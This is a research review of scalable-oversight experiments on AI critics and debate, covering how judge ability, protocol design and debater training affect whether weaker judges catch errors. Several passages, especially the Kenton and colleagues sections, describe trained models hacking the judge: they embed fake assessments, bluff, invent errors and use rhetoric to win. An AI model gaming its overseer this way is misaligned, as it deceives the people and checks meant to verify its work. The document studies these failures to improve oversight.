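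As models grow stronger, their critiques may improve, but their mistakes may also become harder to find. If a share $f$ of answers has flaws and the critic usefully points out a share $h$ of those, then a share $f(1-h)$ of all answers has flaws that the critic misses. A falling $f$ may mean only that people no longer see the flaws, so $h$ is the main measure of whether critiques are keeping up with harder-to-find mistakes.

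Saunders and colleagues had models of each size critique answers from models of every size. The share of summaries in which people could find no flaw rose from under 15% for the weakest models to over 30% for the strongest. Even among summaries in which people had found a flaw, those from larger models were harder to critique. But larger models were also better critics, and this improvement outweighed the added difficulty. When each model critiqued its own flawed summaries, the share of helpful critiques rose with size.

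The result was less clear on four artificial tasks with exact answers, including addition and alphabetizing words. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think critics would always keep up. They had trained their models only to imitate human examples, and said the trend might disappear if models learned both to answer and to critique through reinforcement learning. A model rewarded for answers that nobody finds fault with could learn to make mistakes that are hard to describe.

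Only the larger models could use critiques to improve their answers. Small models' revisions were no better than their first attempts, and were much worse when the models had to revise every answer. For large models, revising with a critique worked better than revising without one, but only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Even then, much of the benefit may have come from the extra computation. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best one may have worked even better.

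### Flaws a model can detect but doesn't describe

A model may recognize that an answer is bad but be unable or unwilling to explain why. That gives a judge little help, because an unexplained warning is hard to check.

Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by having a model write two answers to the same question. In one condition, the model chose the answer it considered less likely to contain a flaw. In the other, it wrote a critique of each answer, people judged how serious each criticism was, and the answer with the less serious criticism was selected. If the model's own choices are better on average, they reflect information that its critiques leave out.

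The model's own picks were better than the critiques on the summaries and a logic task, while the critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. As models grew, the gap stayed about the same size on the summaries. It may have narrowed on most of the artificial tasks, but the trend was the opposite on reading comprehension. Larger models showed no clear sign of getting better at putting everything they had noticed into words.

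Some of the gap on summaries may be harmless. A model might have learned to recognise the style of a human writer who often makes mistakes, and so mark a summary down without identifying a flaw in it. The comparison also gives critiques a small advantage, because a person checks them and can reject a flaw that the model suggested with low confidence.

### Critics for computer code

Later model critics outdid people at finding mistakes in code. In 2022, people still rated human critiques of summaries as much more helpful than the best model's. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained critics at OpenAI with reinforcement learning from human feedback. On code containing a language model's naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the critics' comments to human ones 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors OpenAI paid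 to review code. In ChatGPT training data that people had rated as flawless, the critics found hundreds of errors, although most of those tasks didn't involve code.

Reinforcement learning can evidently produce useful critics, which eases one of the doubts from 2022. But that doesn't settle whether a critic can keep up with the answers of a model that is also improving.

The critics also reported bugs that didn't exist, and these false alarms matter more as answers improve. Suppose a critic flags 80% of flawed programs and 10% of sound ones. If half of all programs have a flaw, 89% of its warnings are correct. If only 5% have one, 30% are correct, even though the critic hasn't changed. A judge who trusts the warnings will reject many sound programs, and one who ignores them will miss real bugs. Contractors working with the critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone and reported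 fewer imaginary ones.

Critics have helped most where a person could check their claims by looking up the passage or following the code. If the judge cannot check the claims, the critic is just another advocate. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that a misleading critique of a good answer can look exactly like a good critique of a bad one.

### Is the critic winning?

On the summaries from 2022, help from a single model got better as the model grew stronger. Flaws in larger models' summaries were harder to find, but the models' ability to find them grew faster. The evidence on the artificial tasks is mixed, and the models did not clearly get better at describing everything they could detect on either kind of task. The code critics of 2024 outperformed paid human reviewers, but that result compares models with people, not weaker models with stronger ones. Newer experiments with proposer-critic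 debate support the use of critics, since a single critique gave most of the benefit of a full debate, though it did not help with every pair of models.

The summaries were also easy to mark, taking people at most about ten minutes each. Critics are meant for work that people can't mark that quickly, or at all, and the lead that Saunders and colleagues measured may not hold for such work. I still expect a stronger critic to be a safer source of help than a stronger advocate, provided the judge can check what the critic points to.

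## How capable must the judge be for debate to help?

A judge can benefit from a debate about a problem it couldn't solve itself. Google's Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of a set of abstract puzzles on its own, but a critic's comments made it much better at judging a stronger model's solutions. Small models, however, often gain nothing from debate, and some become less accurate. This may be because debate helps only judges above some minimum level of ability, though in other results the weakest judges gained the most.

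### Five pairs of models

Elasky and colleagues tested proposer-critic debate with five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge from the same family. Three pairs worked on competitive programming problems and two on the 120 puzzles in ARC-AGI-2. The judge saw the whole problem.

A second copy of the debater model served as the critic and was free to agree with the proposer. The comparison was open consultancy, in which the proposer defended the same solution with no critic present, so debate's lead measures what the critic added:

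| Debater | Judge | Task | Solved alone by debater | Solved alone by judge | Debate's lead in macro-F1 points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
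| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

Debate helped three of the five judges. The first gain depends partly on the judge's instructions, which were to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example. With simpler instructions, the same judge did better in consultancy and debate's lead shrank to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the safer estimate. The study could easily have missed a gain of less than three to five points, so the two null results rule out only large benefits.

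Where debate helped, it did so mostly by making judges accept fewer wrong solutions. The share they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected right solutions about as often as before. A critic could point to an input on which a program fails, or to a part of a puzzle that the proposed rule doesn't fit. Opus 4.5 instead rejected too many right solutions when it saw only the solution, and adding the critic's opening raised its acceptance of right solutions by 33 percentage points.

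A second opinion without criticism didn't have the same effect. On code, Elasky and colleagues gave judges two consultants who each defended their own solution. This didn't significantly change Qwen3.5-35B's score, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's by 5.6 points.

Rebuttals didn't help the judges either. The three judges that benefited from debate did as well with only the solution and the critic's opening as they did after a full debate, and gave the same verdict 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues measured only verdicts, so rebuttals could still be useful for training debaters.

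### Two conditions that held together

Elasky and colleagues argue that a critic helps the judge only if the critic is better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checks the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

To test the first condition, they checked whether the critic's decisions to agree or disagree were more accurate than the judge's verdicts based on the solution alone. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that gained. It was slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair and only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair. All the debater models were better at checking solutions than at writing them, including the two whose judges gained nothing, so this more obvious measure did not predict which pairs would gain.

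For the second condition, the team reviewed transcripts of correct verdicts to see how often the judge had worked something out for itself:

| Judge | Solution only | Solution and critic's opening |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 94% | 97% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 78% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 67% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 61% | 25% |

The two judges that gained nothing checked much less once a critic had spoken. They tended to report that the critic disagreed without finding out whether it was right.

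Even the judges that did check may not have checked very well. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post with further results, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report that Qwen3.5-35B's recall, roughly the share of cases it judged correctly, fell from 0.875 when the critic was right to 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Critics probably make most of their mistakes on harder problems, which would explain some of the drop. Still, the team concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view much of the time.

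Both conditions held in three pairs and neither held in the other two, so the experiment can't show which of them matters. Because there are only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a hypothesis. They add that both conditions are themselves abilities, which can't be cleanly separated from general capability in these pairs.

The evidence for a minimum level of judge ability is weaker still. In the forum post, the team writes that debate helps once a judge is above "a capabilities threshold", but gpt-oss-20B was not a poor judge, scoring 0.789 on code when it saw only the solution, against 0.661 for Qwen3.5-35B. It had little to gain from debate because its critic was no better than it was. Qwen3-4B's critic had almost no advantage over it either. To reveal a threshold, a pair would need both a clearly better critic and a judge too weak to use it, and none of the five pairs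 had both.

### The mathematics results

The forum post adds three pairs working on olympiad-style mathematics problems. These are the judges' macro-F1 scores:

| Debater and judge | Solution only | Consultancy | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
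| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

The first two judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Elasky and colleagues therefore count five successes in eight pairings, and suggest that the ability a judge needs varies by domain.

However, consultancy was a weak baseline here. Hearing the proposer defend its solution made all three judges worse than seeing the solution alone, because they began to accept too many solutions. For gpt-oss-20B, debate only brought performance back to the level it had reached with the solution alone. Only Qwen3.5-35B judged better with a critic than with the solution alone. Anyone deciding whether to add a critic should compare debate with the solution alone as well as with consultancy.

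### A grader with an assistant?

A commenter on the forum post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected that the format isn't adversarial and sounds more like "a scaffolded grader". The commenter argued that researchers studying scalable oversight need to test the adversarial version.

Elasky and colleagues agreed that their debate is collaborative. They had let the critic choose its side to make the comparison with open consultancy fair. They plan to train models on both the collaborative game and a zero-sum one. In the collaborative game, debaters will gain or lose reward when they disagree, and both will lose reward if they agree on a wrong answer.

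A critic that is free to agree has no incentive to mislead, so a judge can do well by copying it. When two debaters must take opposite sides, a judge that always copies the same one is right half the time. The collaborative results therefore show how capable a judge must be when its helper is trying to be accurate, which may be much less capable than it must be when one helper is trying to deceive it.

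The commenter also suspected that macro-F1 favours debate, because it gives higher scores to judges that accept and reject in balanced proportions, and consultancy makes judges accept more. Elasky and colleagues replied that accuracy would have favoured consultancy, since a judge that accepted everything from Opus 4.6 would be right 60.8% of the time. To test the objection, they calculated the score for random verdicts that accepted solutions as often as the judge did in each format. On code, balance alone gave debate an advantage of about one point, compared with the 14 points they had measured. Debate also raised accuracy, by 7.6 points for Qwen3.5-35B on code and by about 11 points for each of the two judges on puzzles. Debate therefore did help, though the size of the gain on code depends heavily on the measure.

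### People and AI models judging the same debates

Carro and colleagues assigned debaters their sides. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One pair concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. According to the true statement, the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market; according to the false one, it funded some research and then lost interest. Someone who believes that reliable supersonic aircraft have never existed will probably choose the false statement.

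The study collected 507 human judgments in five experiments. In the main debate experiment, 92 people chose a statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, with most of the gain coming from people who began with the wrong belief about the general topic. Accuracy in that group rose from 20% to 44%, and accuracy among the rest rose from 62% to 70%, although neither change is statistically significant on its own.

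Consultancy left people slightly less accurate, at 48.8% instead of 51.3%, but raised their average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The gain from debate may be somewhat exaggerated, because the people in that experiment started below 48.5%, the average for people across the whole study. They also finished only nine points more accurate than the consultancy group, with a standard error of about eight points. The changes within the debate group are better evidence, since 19 people switched to the right answer and only four switched away from it.

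Carro and colleagues then gave the debates to AI judges. From the percentages they report, we can work out how many answers each kind of judge changed:

| Judge | Right before debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 58% |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) | 90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) | 96% |
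| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) | 91% |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) | 79% |

Among these AI judges, only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Three small open models did worse after the debates. Llama-3.1-8B fell from 74% to 63%, Qwen2.5-7B from 68% to 59%, and Gemma-3-4B from 72% to 48%, though only Gemma's decline is statistically significant.

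### Does starting accuracy explain the contrast?

Starting accuracy explains much of the difference between people and Claude Sonnet 4. Debate turned about the same share of right answers into wrong ones for both, but people started with far fewer right answers. If people had started at 85% accuracy, and debate had still corrected 35% of their wrong answers and spoiled 11% of their right ones, they would have gained about five percentage points and lost about nine, for a net loss of about four. The loss might have been larger, since the questions that an 85% accurate judge gets wrong are probably harder to correct.

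GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both started at 85% accuracy, but GPT-5.2 improved with debate and Claude Sonnet 4 got worse, so starting accuracy can't explain the difference. GPT-5.2 corrected more of its mistakes and kept nearly all of its right answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the debaters are stronger than the judge, but not by too much or too little, and that Claude Sonnet 4 may be too close in ability to Opus 4.5. That seems unlikely to be the whole reason, because GPT-5.2 is newer and generally stronger than Claude Sonnet 4, so it should be even closer to Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 may be better at weighing arguments.

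Carro and colleagues also lowered the AI judges' average starting accuracy to about 50% by instructing half of them to hold the true general belief and half to hold the false one. Starting low did not guarantee a gain. GPT-4o rose from 54% to 61% and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 50% to 60%, but Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash hardly changed.

These averages combine large changes in opposite directions. When GPT-5.2 was told to hold the true belief, debate raised its accuracy from 86% to 99%. When it was told to hold the false belief, debate lowered its accuracy from 17% to 6%. It seems to have used the debate to play its assigned role more consistently, and a judge playing a role is a poor substitute for one that is really mistaken. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt may have given judges conflicting instructions: to answer from the assigned perspective, but also to revise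 it if the reasons were strong enough.

The small models' losses have a clearer cause. Carro and colleagues showed every debate in both orders, and the small models favoured whichever side came first. With no assigned belief, Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%. A judge that always chose the first speaker would score 50% over the two orders, and Gemma scored 48%. Before the debate, these models could use what they had learned in training, but afterwards their verdicts often depended on the order of the arguments. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no such effect when the researchers tested it with assigned beliefs.

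This is better evidence for a minimum level of ability than the five pairs from Elasky and colleagues, because the debaters knew more than the small judges and the judges still couldn't benefit. But this ability isn't the same as general knowledge. The small models answered about 70% of the questions correctly before the debates, more than the human participants did, yet the people learned more from the debates. The small models lacked the ability to follow an argument.

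Combining several people's verdicts seems to be an easy way to raise judging ability. When Carro and colleagues grouped human judges in threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it, and weighting the votes by confidence brought it to 65%. Panels of AI judges with assigned beliefs did not improve significantly with debate, even with seven members. The judges on those panels were all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, so they probably made many of the same errors.

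### Judges who already have strong opinions

The people in that study knew little about the topics. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) instead used a subject on which people had firm views. Its 68 judges, 34 with mainstream beliefs about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, assessed factual claims such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultants and could cite reference sources. Judges could ask questions. Each person judged several claims, for a total of 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

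| | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All judges | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 56.0% |
| Sceptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate helped both groups by about seven points. That is less than half the gain in Carro and colleagues' experiment, as we'd expect from judges who started more than 20 points higher. Among sceptics, debate's final lead over consultancy was not statistically significant.

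For mainstream judges, debate's advantage over consultancy came almost entirely from protecting answers that were already right. The two methods corrected similar shares of these judges' wrong answers (43% for debate and 42% for consultancy), but debate turned only 13% of their right answers into wrong ones, compared with 36% for consultancy. A lone consultant arguing for the wrong side could talk many of these judges out of a correct view, which happened much less often when an opponent was present.

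Debate had a larger advantage over consultancy among judges who were unsure at the start. They were right 77% of the time after a debate and 56% after a consultancy, compared with 71% and 63% for judges who began confident. Carro and colleagues also saw slightly larger gains among less confident people, but the difference was too small to be reliable.

Rahman and colleagues then replaced the people with AI judges. AI judges given a persona that imitated a participant's background and beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy after a debate, compared with 69.8% for those without one, which was about the same as people. The persona therefore added nearly nine points, more than people gained from the debates. Like the prompt effects in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, this suggests that a judge's ability depends on its instructions as well as the model, so a judge that seems too weak may only have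 poor instructions.

### When the debaters settle the dispute themselves

A judge that can't weigh two opposing arguments might do better if the debaters tried to resolve their disagreement instead. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, using 620 cases in which two strong models had disagreed on a very hard multiple-choice question and one of them was right. They compared debate, in which each model defended its original answer for five rounds, with disagreement resolution, in which the models looked for the exact point on which they differed and either could adopt the other's answer.

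The main judges were GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, which answered only 11% to 26% of the questions correctly without help. Average accuracy was 49.2% after a debate and 62.1% after disagreement resolution. The improvement after debate could be due to the narrower choice, because the debates left two answers, one of which was right, and picking one at random would have scored 50%. Gemma, the same small model whose accuracy collapsed in the study by Carro and colleagues, scored between 41% and 52% on every set of debates.

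Jiang and colleagues then added GPT-4 as a judge and ranked the three judges by their unaided scores on each benchmark. For debates between GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, they compared the effect of disagreement resolution on each rank:

| Judge's rank by unaided score | Disagreement resolution compared with debate |
|---|---|
| Weakest | +6.3 points |
| Stronger | −3.7 points |
| Stronger | −2.8 points |

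The weakest judge gained, and the two stronger ones lost. Jiang and colleagues suggest that weak judges find it easier to confirm a shared conclusion than to choose between sophisticated arguments, while stronger judges can learn from the conflict.

There is a simpler explanation. The two models reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and the judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607. Let $t$ be the share of agreements that are correct, and let $q$ be the chance that the judge picks the right side of a debate. Accuracy is then about $t$ with disagreement resolution and $q$ with debate, so resolution is better whenever

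$$t>q$$

The judge's ability affects $q$ but not $t$. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy after disagreement resolution averaged 56.5%. A judge that decided 50% of debates correctly would therefore gain 6.5 percentage points from switching to resolution, while one that decided 60% correctly would lose 3.5. These hypothetical results match the observed pattern quite closely. The weakest judge gained because its verdicts were no longer used.

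Disagreement resolution can work well if the advisers are good. With GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, it reached 67.6%, slightly above the 64.9% that a judge would have scored by always accepting Kimi's answer. With GPT-4o and Claude, it did worse than always accepting Claude's answer (64.4%) and worse than showing the judge the two models' independent arguments (59.3%). In that pairing, GPT-4o switched answers easily in both directions, and the two models sometimes agreed on the wrong answer. They often reported high confidence in these cases, so the judge had little warning.

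The comparison of stronger and weaker judges also used only one pair of advisers. Jiang and colleagues assume the advisers were generally trying to be accurate and note that a dishonest model could defeat either protocol.

### A minimum ability, or the most to gain?

The best evidence that weaker judges have more to gain comes from an experiment in which Elasky and colleagues kept the programming debates fixed and changed only the judge or its instructions. The debaters were copies of Qwen3.5-122B throughout:

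| Judge | Instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | Sceptical | 0.692 | 0.833 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Simpler | 0.774 | 0.847 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Sceptical | 0.805 | 0.837 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Simpler | 0.820 | 0.839 | 1.9 |

The score after a debate hardly changed. As the judge got better at finding errors by itself, it needed the critic less. Giving the smaller judge a critic helped more than replacing that judge with the larger model, since the smaller judge scored 0.833 with a critic and the larger one scored 0.805 without one.

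The weakest judges, however, don't gain the most from debate. The small open models lost accuracy in the study by Carro and colleagues, Gemma's accuracy was close to chance in the one by Jiang and colleagues, and Gemma 7B gained nothing even on hidden-text tasks in the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues. A weak judge has the most room to improve, but it has to be able to tell which side deserves to be believed. The benefit is probably largest for judges of intermediate ability, though no experiment has tested judges across the full range of ability on the same set of debates.

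The minimum ability a judge needs should depend on the protocol. When the debaters must take opposite sides, a judge can't do well by copying one of them, so it has to evaluate the arguments itself. The small models failed in this setting. When a critic is free to agree, a judge that copies it will be as accurate as the critic. When the advisers settle their dispute first, even a judge that accepts everything they say will be as accurate as they are. So a protocol that leaves less for the judge to decide can help weaker judges, which largely resolves the problem that the judges with the most to gain may lack the ability to benefit.

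A judge that succeeds by copying its helper provides less oversight, because it can't tell whether the helper is accurate or deceptive and will fail if it copies a deceptive one. For scalable oversight, the more important threshold is therefore the ability to notice when the helper is wrong. Qwen3.5-35B gained 14 points from its critic, but its recall was below one half when the critic was mistaken. Even a judge that benefits a great deal from debate may not meet that threshold.

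## What changes when models are trained to debate instead of prompted?

Training has made debaters more useful to the judge in some experiments, but it has also taught critics to sway the judge with bad arguments. Which effect was stronger seems to have depended a lot on the debate's rules, especially how much the critic could write. Only a handful of experiments have tested this training, most of them on short stories or competition mathematics.

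Training is a harder test of debate than prompting or sampling because it puts much more pressure on the debater to win. A trick found in one draft in 10,000 stays rare when a debater chooses among 16 drafts. In training, each update builds on the last, so if every update doubled the odds of the trick, the debater would use it in most turns after 14 updates.

Kenton and colleagues see the critic's job as making the training reward accurate. Once training is over, they keep only the model's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts, and they accept that the critic may lie as long as the model's answers become correct and well behaved.

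### Trained debaters and a hidden story

In a 2023 experiment with Claude 2, Anthropic trained debaters but found no strong link between their skill and judge accuracy (*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*). *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported the first clear gain in judge accuracy. For that paper, researchers at New York University trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to debate QuALITY stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater spoke twice and saw its opponent's first speech before writing its second.

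The judge was GPT-4-Turbo, which the team had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier debate experiments. Without fine-tuning, it agreed with lone consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

The debater began by imitating transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. Then it learned from debates against itself. At each of its turns it wrote two alternative speeches for the same side, and the team played the debate out from both. A speech's reward, $r$, was the judge's average final confidence in that side. Training pushed the model to prefer speech 0 to speech 1 with probability

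$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-7(r_0-r_1)}}$$

If the judge ended up 70% confident after one speech and 50% confident after the other, the model learned to prefer the more convincing speech with a probability of about 80%. This method doesn't use the correct answer and is a variant of direct preference optimisation, which adjusts a model using comparisons between its own outputs.

Self-play raised the debater's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points (p < 10⁻⁶). The team trained consultants in a similar way. The judge believed them more often, up from 36% to about 50% of the time, but its accuracy showed no upward trend.

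To find out where debate's advantage came from, the researchers compared it with three kinds of consultancy on 433 questions:

| Format | What the judge reads | Judge accuracy, averaged over all stages of training |
|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One side's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | Each side's case separately, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both cases together, each written without seeing the other | 75% |
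| Debate | Both cases, with a chance to reply | 77% |

Debate scored nine points higher than single consultancy, and seven of those points therefore came from letting the judge weigh both sides. The exchange between debaters and training against an opponent together added at most two. The team found little sign that rebuttals affected verdicts, which fits its finding that one-turn debates worked just as well.

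An opponent may matter more during training than during the debate itself. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it had before self-play. The consultant quoted 70% fewer, though this varied so much that the drop was barely significant. In its second speech, 98% of the consultant's quotations repeated ones from its first. The debater's skills also carried over to a different judge. Debaters' win rates with the trained judge and with an ordinary GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98, compared with 0.51 for consultants, so the consultant seems to have learned what worked on the trained judge in particular.

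The judge, GPT-4-Turbo, was far more capable than the Llama 3 8B debaters, whose only advantage was that they had read the story. The result therefore doesn't show that a weak judge can supervise stronger trained debaters.

### The same rise without a debate

An earlier, preliminary version of the experiment was less favourable to debate. The same team built 16 debaters from Llama 2 13B and Mixtral 8x7B, varying the underlying model, the training and the number of drafts, and each side gave a single speech. Stronger debaters again made the judge more accurate, but accuracy rose almost identically when the judge read two consultants' speeches side by side. Overall accuracy also did not differ significantly between the two formats (p = 0.38).

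The rise also appeared in double consultancy, so it isn't evidence for debate in particular. This didn't surprise the researchers, because debaters who speak only once can't answer each other. They expected any advantage for debate to emerge in longer debates. In the final experiment, double consultancy no longer showed the rise.

The second turn is one possible reason. Another is that the final experiment varied only how long one model had trained, while the preliminary one also compared different models. A more capable model probably finds better quotations with or without an opponent, but more training as a consultant taught Llama 3 to quote less. If that is right, greater capability can help a judge in either format, while more training to win helps only when the model has an opponent.

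The preliminary work also showed that training a judge can make it harder to mislead. Two simple additions to the wrong side's speech each raised the ordinary GPT-4-Turbo judge's error rate by ten points, but neither had any effect on the fine-tuned judge.

### Competition mathematics with a weaker judge

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a larger experiment in which nothing was hidden and the judge was the weaker model. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed unchanged throughout training. On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the problems held out from training, and the model being trained soon passed that level.

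A single model played both proposer and critic, and in either role it could reason privately before writing. The team compared three sources of reward:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy of the proposer's answers on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

Training with an answer key serves as an approximate upper limit. Debate closed this share of the gap between that limit and training with the judge alone:

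$$\frac{74.7-72.6}{77.3-72.6}=\frac{2.1}{4.7}\approx 45\%$$

The 45% figure is rough. The published intervals imply standard errors of about half a percentage point for the two judge-based accuracies and three quarters of a point for the answer-key accuracy, so the true share could plausibly be from about 15% to 75%. Even that range is too narrow, because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. The 77.3% also comes from a single training run, while the result without a critic comes from three runs and the result with a critic from four.

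What happened after the peak matters more, because developers who have no answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training there. Without a critic, the proposer went on to hack the judge and its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer and accuracy held near its peak.

One problem shows how the judge failed. During the day, a boss puts letters numbered 1 to 9 on a pile in order, and a secretary types whichever is on top. The secretary has typed letter 8 by lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the letters that remain? Any $k$ of the first seven letters may be left. Letter 9 can come at any of $k+1$ places among them, or the secretary may already have typed it, so the total is

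$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2)=704$$

The proposer assumed that letter 9 always came first after lunch and counted only the 128 possible sets. It added assurances that the argument was sound and easy to follow. The judge restated the argument and accepted it.

By 30% of the way through training without a critic, about 90% of the proposer's solutions included an assessment of the solution written as if by someone else. The judge's own assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

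A critic could stop such errors. On another problem, the proposer claimed that an expression had a minimum of about 15.86, when the true minimum is about 15.97. It had found a condition that the variables must satisfy, but hadn't checked whether any positive numbers reached the limit. The critic pointed out in fewer than 100 words that none did, and the judge rejected the solution.

Debate training also trained the proposer more slowly. Kenton and colleagues made each update a quarter of the usual size to keep two-player training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. Some of the judge's apparent resilience could therefore come from slower training rather than the critic. However, when the team matched proposers and critics from different stages of training, the proposer seemed to stop improving after about 40% of the run and the critic after about 25%,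 and the judge held up long after both points. Training the proposer with equally small updates but no critic would better separate the two explanations.

The team also prompted the proposer to write convincing solutions with wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the proposer reached about the same peak accuracy as it did without it. This is a weak test, because training can override a prompt more easily than it can remove a learned habit of deceiving people.

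Having the judge choose the better of two solutions, without adding a critic, did not help. The proposer learned to game the judge faster than when the judge read one solution at a time. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) found the opposite in a different setting, where models were trained to investigate other models for hidden behaviours. These auditors gamed single scores, but comparisons between two investigations were harder to game. Comparison therefore isn't a dependable substitute for a critic, though it may suit some tasks.

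### The critic also learned to win

Kenton and colleagues had to limit how much the critic could write. In preliminary runs without a limit, its critiques grew longer, it won almost every debate, and the accuracy of the proposer's answers fell sharply. The judge favoured long critiques, and the critic also had the advantage of seeing the solution before choosing its attack. Penalties for exceeding limits of 50, 100 or 150 words kept the game balanced.

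The 150-word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. It also did not make the critic honest. The trained critic pointed out real mistakes and skipped steps, but it also quibbled about the wording of problems and relied on emphatic language. The team had tried one prompt that told the critic to confirm correct solutions and another that told it to make the strongest case against every solution. By the end of training, the critic behaved the same way under both because it earned a reward only for rejections. Kenton and colleagues think judge hacking is the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

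The team then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and holding its written response to under 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. It now mattered more how many turns the judge read:

| Turns before the verdict | Standard judge | Weakened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Solution | Verdicts become steadily less informative | Verdicts deteriorate fastest |
| Solution and critique | Verdicts stay informative much longer | Better, but much less stable than with the standard judge |
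| Solution, critique and rebuttal | No further advantage in preliminary runs | Best of the three |

Training under the weakened judge with a rebuttal nearly matched the accuracy of training under the standard judge with a critique alone. The weakened judge's verdicts were less informative from the start but deteriorated at about the same rate. Kenton and colleagues suspect that this rate may matter more than the starting level, though a poorer starting level does slow learning. Weakening the judge also widened the capability gap, so the comparison can't show whether the judge's strength or the gap determines how quickly judge hacking develops.

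The transcripts were less encouraging than the scores. When arguing before the weakened judge, the critic often bluffed by inventing errors, and the proposer replied with equally aggressive rhetoric. The rebuttal still improved the verdicts and the proposer's first answers, and those answers are what matter when developers discard everything else. But it is risky to depend on a judge that reaches better verdicts by reading two bluffing models.

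### Honest persuasion was slow to learn

Perhaps the critic bluffed because it couldn't identify the wrong solutions. To test this, Kenton and colleagues froze the proposer and trained only the critic, this time with the answer key.

In one version, the critic earned its reward by correctly classifying solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do this reasonably well. In the other, it earned its reward when the judge reached the correct verdict, whether the solution was right or wrong. It improved only slowly in this version, so convincing the judge was evidently harder for it than classifying solutions.

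The team suggests that the judge may have been too hard to sway or too noisy. If the judge reaches the same verdict in 95% of cases whatever the critic writes, even the best critique changes the outcome only one time in 20, and random variation between votes can easily hide the difference. A critic rewarded only for rejections has a simpler task, since it can use the same approach on every solution.

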